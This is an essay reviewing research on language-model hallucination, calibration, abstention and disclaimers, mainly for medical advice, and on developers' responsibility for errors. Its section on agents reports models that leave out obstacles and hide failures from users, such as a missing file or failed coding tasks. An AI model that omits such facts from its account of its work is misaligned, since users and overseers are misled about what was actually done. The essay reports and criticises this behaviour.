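Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to produce text that resembles an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how each stage encourages guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

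"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. A person's name doesn't reveal when they were born, so a model can reliably get a birthday right only if the date appeared in its training text.

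A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often a model will be asked about facts that were missing from its training text. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays people later ask about will be missing from it. A model that answers anyway will get nearly all of those wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should then be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

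Their general result compares producing statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Anyone can use a model as a sorter by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of errors when producing statements must then be at least about twice its sorting error rate. The proof assumes that there are many more plausible false statements than true ones, as there are with birthdays. It also assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining tends to ensure.

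Hallucination is still avoidable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. The errors come from pretraining, but a developer could still teach the model to abstain in post-training.

Kalai and colleagues think developers fail to do this because of how they test their models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, which are tests used to compare models. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth uses an AI grader, which may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a flawed answer. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to train a model that always answers, even when it has to guess.

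This second part is an argument about incentives, and the paper has no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 fit the argument. They show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after later training. That training changed many things at once, though, so the plots don't show that the tests caused the decline.

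### A score that rewards abstaining

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the confidence threshold is t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores minus t/(1 − t).

Suppose the model's chance of being right is p. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, so answering is worthwhile only if p > t.

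With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1. Ordinary grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

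The invented assistant B from the start of this discussion answered 60 medical questions at 90% confidence and got 54 right. It answered another 40 at 65% confidence and got 26 right. The best policy for B depends on the penalty.

| Scoring rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | B answers all 100 | B answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 80 | 54 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 48 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 36 |
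| t = 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 0 |

Choosing the threshold t is partly a moral decision, because setting it at 0.9 means counting a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right one is good. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake is likely to do, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as they are stated in the question.

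The rule also assumes that an abstention harms nobody. That is reasonable for a man who can ask a pharmacist in the morning, but not for an uninsured woman who has found a lump and has nobody else to ask. Suppose an abstention scores −1 for her instead of 0. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering is then better than abstaining whenever p is above 0.5, instead of 0.75. The access argument therefore supports a lower threshold for her, if the developer can tell who she is. It doesn't support a confident tone, because an assistant can give her an answer that is 60% likely to be right and tell her so.

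### How researchers measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A third invented assistant, C, also gets 80 of 100 questions right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points too high |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points too high |
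| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too low |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary, is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For C it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.5 points. C's average confidence is 83.5%, only 3.5 points above its accuracy, because its underconfidence on some answers partly cancels its overconfidence on others. B has a calibration error of zero, and A, which gave every answer 100% confidence, has a calibration error of 20 points.

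An assistant that always says 80% also has an error of zero if 80% of its answers are right. Researchers therefore measure discrimination as well, often with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. B scores about 0.69, and the assistant that always says 80% scores 0.5.

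The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) over all the answers, so lower is better. A scores 0.20, the assistant that always says 80% scores 0.16, and B scores 0.145.

Discrimination determines how much accuracy an assistant gains by abstaining. If B answers only the 60 questions it is more confident about, its coverage falls from 100% to 60% and its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The assistant that always reports 80% confidence has no basis for choosing which questions to drop, so its accuracy would stay at about 80% however few it answered.

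### Medical tests of confidence and abstention

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. For a second test, they replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." The table leaves out Llama 3 because the paper's figures for it in the second test are inconsistent.

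| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Abstained once the right answer was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 78.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, whereas Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave every answer with near certainty and was wrong half the time. Yet GPT-5 abstained less often than any other model in the table when no right answer was available, so good calibration on ordinary questions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should.

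The second test is not quite fair, though. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and the options are vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "insufficient information." The question contains all the information needed, and the right reply is that vitamin C is missing from the list. The format does not allow that reply, so some models may have picked the nearest option because "insufficient information" was also false. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o, so its stated confidence gave some warning even though its choice of option did not.

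Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence barely changed, and the paper treats this as a failure. But the researchers had removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to become less confident.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took questions from American medical licensing exams and a commercial question bank, and had GPT-4.1-mini delete details needed to reach the answer. Each question came with and without an option to abstain. Human annotators checked a sample of the shortened questions and thought abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of them.

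The model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where the annotators thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71.43% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains without need. That conclusion is generous, since the annotators would have agreed with about 78% of abstentions made at random. The percentages would fit a sample of 49 questions with 7 abstentions, which is too few to show much about how well the model chose when to abstain. They are better evidence that it abstained far too rarely.

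Offering the option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. So a model's tendency to abstain seems to depend more on how the question is asked than on whether it can be answered.

The models' probabilities were still useful. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of the questions to work out how many answer options they had to keep for each question to include the right one at least 90% of the time. They had to keep more options when a model spread its probability widely, and the model was generally less accurate on those questions. A developer can therefore use a model's probabilities as a warning even when its answer doesn't contain one.

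The hardest results come from brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight models with public weights 3,888 single MRI images. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and the rest from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model classified each image as showing or not showing a tumour or other gross abnormality, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

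A hospital might want to accept a model's confident answers and send the other images to a clinician. The researchers tried every possible confidence cut-off on the patients' images and chose among them after seeing the results, which favors the models, but no cut-off brought any model's error rate on the accepted answers down to 5%. If they allowed 10% errors, the best model, Google's Gemma-4-12B, could handle 24.4% of the images, and no other model could handle more than 2.5%.

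The models' confidence depended mostly on which answer they gave. Whether it was right or wrong, Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% confidence when it reported a tumour and about 91% when it answered "no". MedGemma-4B, which Google trained for medicine, averaged 95% confidence while missing more than half of the abnormal images.

The meaning of a figure like Gemma's 97% also depends on how many of a clinic's images are abnormal. Among the glioma patients' images, 70% were abnormal, and 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% had been abnormal, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong, because there would have been many more normal images to misread. A test on healthy volunteers alone would mislead in the opposite way, by making the models that almost never report a tumour look safest, although they miss the most tumours.

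The correct answers came from experts' outlines of abnormal tissue, drawn using several kinds of scan, so a single image may not have shown everything they marked. But when the researchers kept only large abnormalities and clearly distant normal images, still no cut-off met the 5% target for any of the four models they rechecked. These were fairly small models reading one image at a time, so the result doesn't show how the strongest current assistants would do.

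### Results for current models

Newer models do better on general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from several fields. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring is in effect Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

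When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. On Artificial Analysis's most recent list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On a slightly earlier list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the latest list, at 68%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon was right at most 68% of the time, so it was wrong on at most 14% of the questions, and it leads on score because it made fewer mistakes.

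A stricter threshold would widen that lead. At t = 0.75, Fable 5.1's score would fall to about 2, while Gemini 4 Carbon's would be at least 26. Someone who would be badly hurt by a wrong answer may therefore be better off asking a less knowledgeable model.

A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%, most likely because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

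Developers report their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, a much older model than GPT-6 Astra, reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect in tests designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and that 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. A reply usually makes several claims, so users meet errors more often than the 0.8% figure suggests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, which for Anthropic includes not guessing when confidence is low.

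OpenAI's percentages are much lower than those on AA-Omniscience mainly because ordinary conversations contain easier questions. Neither kind of test measures whether a model would notice that a patient had left out a vital detail.

### Training a model to judge its evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to do something close to that. They divided each clinical case into parts, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the test results, and made several versions with different parts missing. A model answered each version ten times, and they counted how often it was right. They then trained the model to predict that success rate before answering, using its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" as its confidence.

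One case concerns a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and has not passed stool since birth. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. With only the history, the model diagnosed him correctly in 2 of 10 attempts, but its confidence before training was 96%. Its success rate rose to 40% with an X-ray and 100% with a biopsy result. After training, its confidence was 50% with the history alone, 51% with the X-ray and 97% with the biopsy. It was still overconfident at that first stage, but its confidence was now high only with the biopsy, which settled the diagnosis.

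Across four models and three sets of questions, the method reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. It also made abstaining more worthwhile. On one set of medical questions, the model was 74.0% accurate when it answered only the half it was most confident about, compared with 65.4% before training. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when it answered only the most confident tenth, but this left the other nine tenths unanswered.

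The training requires cases with known answers and ten graded attempts at each version of a case. One of the datasets had 840 versions of 140 patients' cases, so it required 8,400 graded answers. The confidence is specific to the model that produced those answers, so a developer would have to check it again after changing the model, and perhaps repeat the training. Li and colleagues have not tried the method in a live conversation, where nobody might have thought to ask about the missing detail.

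A second method deals with questions about medical images. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) showed a model each question with the real image and again with a black rectangle in its place, and also varied the wrong answer options. They then trained the model to be less confident when losing the image made it less accurate. For MedGemma-4B, average calibration error over three tests fell from 41.6 points to 15.5, and accuracy did not fall.

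Two results were weaker than the averages. On the easiest test, calibration error rose from 14.6 points to 18.4, although the model became far better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the hardest test, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, calibration error fell from 65.6 points to 18.4, but AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. The model had become suitably doubtful about that kind of question but still could not tell which of its answers were wrong. That doubt is still useful, because a user can take all questions of that kind elsewhere.

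Both methods keep the model that writes the answers and adjust the confidence assigned to them. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, instead trained a medical model to give a probability to every possible answer without writing text. This cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten. Accuracy stayed about the same, except that the model became worse at counting cells. The method works only when someone can list the possible answers beforehand, which rules out most conversations with an assistant.

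### When only the developer can see the limit

Morton's professor, Ruth, could not see that she was bad at breaking bad news, and nobody kept a record of how her students fared afterwards. MedGemma-4B's 95% confidence is no better a guide to its limits than Ruth's manner was to hers. But Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found those limits by comparing its answers with known results, and the model's developer could do the same before anyone relied on it.

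One model may even be able to predict another's errors. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on how often a different model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded, without showing it any of Kimi's answers. The Qwen model then predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did. A developer therefore cannot excuse an assistant's overconfidence by saying that only the assistant could have known it was likely to be wrong.

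The developer might reply that it knows only average error rates. It may have found that a fifth of the assistant's answers to some kind of question are wrong without knowing which fifth. When a man gets a wrong answer about his medication, the developer could truthfully say that nobody knew this answer was wrong.

If a developer knows how often its assistant gets a kind of question wrong and does nothing about it, not knowing which answers are wrong is a poor excuse. Suppose a pharmacist learns that one bottle in five from a delivery has the wrong label, but she can't tell which ones by looking. She may not hand them out and then plead ignorance when one hurts someone. She has to return the delivery, have each bottle tested, or at least tell her customers. Similarly, the developer can make the assistant abstain from that kind of question, add a check before the answer goes out, or warn the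 user.

Kalai and colleagues' account suggests another defence: the whole industry rewards guessing. A company whose assistant abstained more often would fall behind on nine of the ten benchmarks they examined, and might lose customers to a rival whose assistant guesses. This pressure is real, and one company can't change everyone's tests, but it can choose what to train its own assistant for. OpenAI's Model Spec ranked a confident wrong answer below no answer more than a year before the company's researchers pointed out that most tests score the two the same.

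Ignorance of an assistant's limits is a better excuse when nobody can measure them. These methods all need questions with known answers, but competent physicians disagreed about where the asthma patient in the Mount Sinai test should go. A developer also can't try its assistant on the patients of every clinic that might adopt it. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues conclude that someone has to check a model's stated confidence on the people it will serve before anyone acts on it. The hospital that deploys the model is usually best placed to do this. If the hospital relies on a test of healthy volunteers, it may bear much of the blame for the tumours the model misses.

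A developer that avoids measuring its assistant's limits is no less to blame than Clifford's shipowner, who did not inspect his ship. Testing also takes little work compared with surveying a ship. Someone has to write and mark the questions, but collecting 8,400 answers is very little work for a company whose assistant gives health advice to millions of people a week. As limits become easier to find, a developer can attribute fewer failures to bad luck.

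Some errors will remain even after good measurement and training. After B abstains on its 40 doubtful questions, 6 of its 60 remaining answers are still wrong, and nobody can say beforehand which 6. If the developer has measured that error rate, reduced it as far as it reasonably can and been open about it, the developer may not be to blame for any of these errors. But even the negligence view requires a helper to check an answer once there is a reason to doubt it, and a measured error rate is such a reason. The developer knows that about one in ten people who get a confident answer will get a wrong one, so it has to look for those cases.

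## Whether telling users about those limits is enough

A developer that has measured how often its assistant is wrong can tell users and let them decide how much to trust it. Good professionals do something similar, as when a divorce solicitor tells a client that someone else should handle his tax question. Whether this is enough depends on what the assistant tells people and what they do in response.

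### Three kinds of disclosure

Suppose a woman stabs her hand with a garden fork and asks an assistant whether she needs a tetanus jab. It replies that she probably doesn't, because most adults had the vaccine as children. The developer could tell her about the assistant's limits in at least three ways.

A standing notice appears beside every conversation: "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." A status disclaimer is a sentence in the reply about what the assistant is not, such as "I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice" or, if the question is about a will, "I'm not a lawyer." A specific disclosure describes a limit of the particular answer: "I don't know when you last had a tetanus jab, and my answer depends on it. If it was more than five years ago, or you can't find out, ring a nurse or pharmacist today, because soil can carry tetanus."

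The standing notice is true, but it applies equally when she asks how to spell "tetanus," so it gives her no reason to check this answer in particular. If she checked every answer, she would hardly need the assistant. The status disclaimer would help someone who believed a doctor was typing. It also reminds the woman, who probably already knew, that it would be better to ask a doctor.

With the specific disclosure, she can look for her vaccination record and knows whom to ring, and how soon, if she can't find it. She can also see the mistake in the original answer, which was based on the assumption that childhood jabs were enough.

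Asking her when she had her last jab would have been better still. When the user knows the missing fact, the assistant can get it in a few seconds by asking. If it only discloses its limits, she has to work out what follows from them.

Advice to see a professional differs slightly from all of these because it directs the user elsewhere without expressing any doubt about the answer. Even an overconfident reply can end with it, so researchers count it separately from disclaimers.

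### How often assistants disclose

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted both in 35,055 replies from 41 models. They wrote 19 cases, most about a mental illness such as panic disorder or bulimia. Each case had three versions: a clinician's terse notes on a patient, a caregiver's account of a loved one, and the person's own hurried message. The researchers paired every version with each of five questions, which were either open requests for recommendations or questions about one kind of treatment, and sent each pairing to every model three times.

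They then used a language model to classify the replies. The model labeled 85% as advising the user to see a professional and 11% as containing a status disclaimer. Patients and caregivers got the advice in 95% of replies, and clinicians in 66%. These figures are approximate. In a sample of 200 replies, human readers found the advice in 74%, compared with the language model's 85%, and disagreed with each other about nearly a quarter of the replies.

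It makes sense for models to respond somewhat differently to clinicians and patients, since a psychiatrist doesn't need to be told to consult a psychiatrist. But the models had only the wording of the message to tell them apart. A patient who pasted in a line from her own medical notes might look like a clinician and not get that advice.

The advice is also so common that patients can't learn much from it about how serious their problem is. Two of the 19 cases were controls, one about ordinary grief three weeks after a spouse's death and the other about mild stress. Even if every reply to a patient or caregiver about the other 17 cases contained the advice, roughly half of the replies about grief and stress must have contained it too.

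Status disclaimers vary much more between models. Twenty-one of the models gave one in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. The company's newer Qwen 3.8 Max gave one in at most 4% of its replies to any of the three groups. The rate therefore seems to depend more on how a developer trains each model than on what the model can do.

Disclaimers used to be more common, at least for medical questions in general. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that people often type into search engines, asking each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, so "consult your physician" did not count. The average disclaimer rate fell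 from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The decline was less smooth than those averages make it look. The 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies, and without it the 2024 average would have been little more than 1%.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the later figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. Even if the other three models from 2025 gave none, the average for the four would be about 10%.

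The 11% that Flathers and colleagues found does not show that disclaimers have since become more common again, because the two teams defined them differently and models add them to answers about mental health more often than to most others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, included one in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of its replies about the safety of medicines. Both teams also used the models through programming interfaces rather than apps, so they would not have seen a standing notice displayed in an app.

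Sharma and colleagues consider the decline a danger to patients. They found that models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, and worry that people will trust fluent answers too much. A more accurate model does have less to disclaim, but the uneven use of disclaimers across topics is harder to defend. Over all the years, models gave them in 12.6% of replies about mental health, but only 4.8% of replies about emergencies and 2.5% of replies about medicines, where an answer like the one about ibuprofen can put someone in hospital.

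Neither team counted specific disclosures of the kind that would have helped the woman with the garden fork. Flathers and colleagues came closest when they searched for conditions that models attached to their recommendations. Of the 541 replies about generalised anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against using it as the first treatment. These caveats about the drug are useful, but they don't show how likely the model is to have misjudged the case.

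Models may also warn patients while leaving out information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it to 92% of clinicians, 36% of caregivers and 18% of patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. Some caution is reasonable, because the drug is a stimulant and requires a prescription. But a patient who reads only that she should see a doctor won't know to ask about lisdexamfetamine.

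### Obstacles that agents leave out

Many assistants now work as agents, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions, and they can fail to report what went wrong. Suppose a man asks his assistant to read three care-home contracts and tell him which home would let his mother keep her dog. One file won't open, so the assistant compares the other two and recommends a home without mentioning the third. Everything in its report may be true, but he will think it read all three contracts, and he would not learn otherwise from a general notice about the assistant's limits.

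OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem, titled "Blocker Deception." OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as the earlier model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't give the comparison. A doubling is also hard to interpret without the starting rate.

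OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This shows that the models could report many of the obstacles they had left out, so it is harder for a developer to blame such omissions on the limits of the technology. A company that builds a different product on the same models may have to write and test similar instructions itself.

When an agent reports that a job is done, Owen advises programmers to check by running the tests and reading the changes. That is sensible for programmers, who know how to do it. But the man with the contracts could check only by reading them himself, which is the job he wanted to hand over.

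### How much confidence people read into an answer

An assistant's uncertainty helps users only if its words convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how confident people become from reading a model's explanation. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants didn't see the probability the model assigned to each answer, which researchers can calculate but users normally don't see.

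Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answer questions on academic subjects and trivia. They chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities were a better guide, both to overall accuracy and to which answers were wrong. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

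In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. The 179 participants trusted answers less when the explanation opened with doubt. They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own probability, people judged the answers more accurately and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

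These results suggest that specific disclosure can work, because people adjust when a model expresses doubt. But most participants knew little about the topics, so they had to rely on the wording, and a confident opening would also raise their trust in a wrong answer. The experiments used old models, and nothing serious depended on the answers. Someone with a wounded hand might read more carefully than the participants did, or less carefully if she was frightened.

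Expressing doubt is useful only if the assistant does it when it is likely to be wrong. Reviewing earlier research, Tang and Chen conclude that the confidence medical models report is a poor guide to whether they are right. They attribute this to the training that makes models useful, because it raises accuracy but also inflates confidence. Developers therefore have to calibrate an assistant's confidence before phrases like "I'm fairly sure" can help users.

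### What clinicians do when a model abstains

Abstaining looks safer than giving a doubtful answer, because it gives the user nothing false to believe. Researchers who simulate its benefits usually assume that when a model abstains, people make the same decisions they would have made without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states.

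The clinicians decided how to treat patients described in written cases, which the researchers based on 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term disease of the airways. A patient can have any combination of these, and each cause needs its own treatment. A model scored how likely each cause was for every patient.

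Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was usually wrong about at least one cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores. For the other 134, they replaced the unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you." They used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the model abstained almost exactly when it should have. The table shows how clinicians did on the causes that the model usually got wrong.

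| | No model | Saw the model's scores | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong scores from the model led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments. Having the model abstain removed nearly all of that increase, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the model abstained, about as many as when they saw its scores and 11 percentage points more than when they worked without it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, in this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

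The evidence about diagnoses is weaker. Clinicians missed 46% of them when the model abstained and 39% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was 62% with abstention and 63% without the model, so by that measure abstention worked. Clinicians also always saw the cases without the model first, so tiredness may have contributed to the missed treatments.

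Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the model's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or they may have thought more readily of the conditions for which they could see a score. Before the six cases with the model, everyone in the abstention group had to confirm that "defers" did not mean the condition was absent. If some of them still read it that way, a general explanation given once did not prevent the mistake with a particular patient, which is discouraging for standing notices because they work in much the same way.

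Experience with such tools may help. When the model abstained, clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than when they worked without it, while newcomers missed 13 points more. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Even if practice teaches people how to interpret an abstention, someone who asks an assistant about chest pain only once gets no practice.

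In the example of 1,000 worried people, the assistant that sometimes abstained did best because the people it could not advise used their own judgment. If patients react as these clinicians did, some people who would have sought help will stay at home, and the advantage will be smaller. An abstention should therefore come with a next step: "I can't tell whether this pain is from your heart. That doesn't mean it's harmless, so get emergency help now." The clinicians never saw a message like this, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would work better.

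### Respecting the user or protecting the provider

One argument for disclosure is that it respects the user's judgment. Suppose a cellist with a trapped nerve in her wrist asks an assistant whether to have surgery before a concert tour. She may reasonably accept a risk that a cautious adviser would not. If the assistant recommends surgery and hides that the evidence is weak, it has made part of the decision for her. If it tells her, she can get a second opinion or knowingly take the risk.

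Disclosure also lets a developer offer imperfect help honestly. The alternative is often to refuse, which takes away users' choice to accept a doubtful answer over none. Without disclosure, many users would take a risk they had not agreed to, because people tend to overestimate how often models are right.

This argument supports specific disclosure much more than the other kinds. The cellist learns nothing from "This assistant can make mistakes" that would change her decision about surgery.

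The main objection is that a blanket warning protects the provider without meeting the user's need. It costs almost nothing, and a company can point to it in court. Users also learn little from it about the assistant's actual limits, because the same words would fit an assistant that was wrong once in a thousand answers or once in three. OpenAI gave this kind of warning when it opened its health feature, saying that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong. A company that treats such a warning as a solution to the errors is acting in the bad faith Tronto described, because it claims to have taken care of a problem that nobody has worked on.

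The objection does not show that blanket warnings are always insincere or useless, since someone who has never used an AI system may need to hear that it can be wrong. Such warnings do harm mainly when they replace something better or teach people to skip all warnings. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case and the risk of misunderstanding. Adapting the disclaimers would be valuable, but including one in every reply could undermine this, because a reader who has seen one under a hundred harmless answers may not notice that the next one is different.

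### When disclosure fulfils the duty

Suppose a man brings a sick tortoise to a vet who has treated only cats and dogs. She tells him she doesn't know tortoises, refers him to a nearby colleague who does, and explains how to keep the animal warm on the way. She has given competent care without treating the tortoise, because her honesty about her limits helps it get treated. A sign in her waiting room saying that vets sometimes make mistakes would not have told him that he needed a different vet.

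Similarly, disclosure fulfils the duty of competence when it helps meet the user's need. It has to identify what is doubtful in the particular answer, and the user has to be able to act on it. The specific disclosure about tetanus meets this standard for a woman who can ring a pharmacist.

A disclosure that the user can't act on can only excuse the provider. Suppose an assistant truthfully tells the uninsured woman with the lump in her armpit that nobody can judge the lump from a description, then looks for a clinic she can afford and finds none. Care has failed because her need is unmet, but the developer has been honest and may not be to blame. Similarly, the mathematics teacher who warned the parents was blameless, but his pupils still couldn't do fractions. If the assistant had found the woman a free clinic, the same honesty would have been part of good care.

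Disclosure does not excuse a fault that the provider could reasonably have fixed. A landlord who discovers a rotten stair may hang a warning sign on it until a carpenter can come. If he still hasn't repaired the stair after a year and a tenant falls, he is to blame even though he warned her. He is more to blame if the sign hangs in the hallway and says only that stairs can be dangerous, without identifying the rotten one.

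A developer is in the landlord's position if it finds that its assistant rarely asks people what other medicines they take. While the developer works on a fix, it can tell users to list all their medicines because the assistant may not ask. That warning would have given the man with the bad back a reason to mention his ramipril and his water tablet. But it would have left him to raise them himself, when a competent pharmacist would have asked, so the developer still has to train the assistant to ask.
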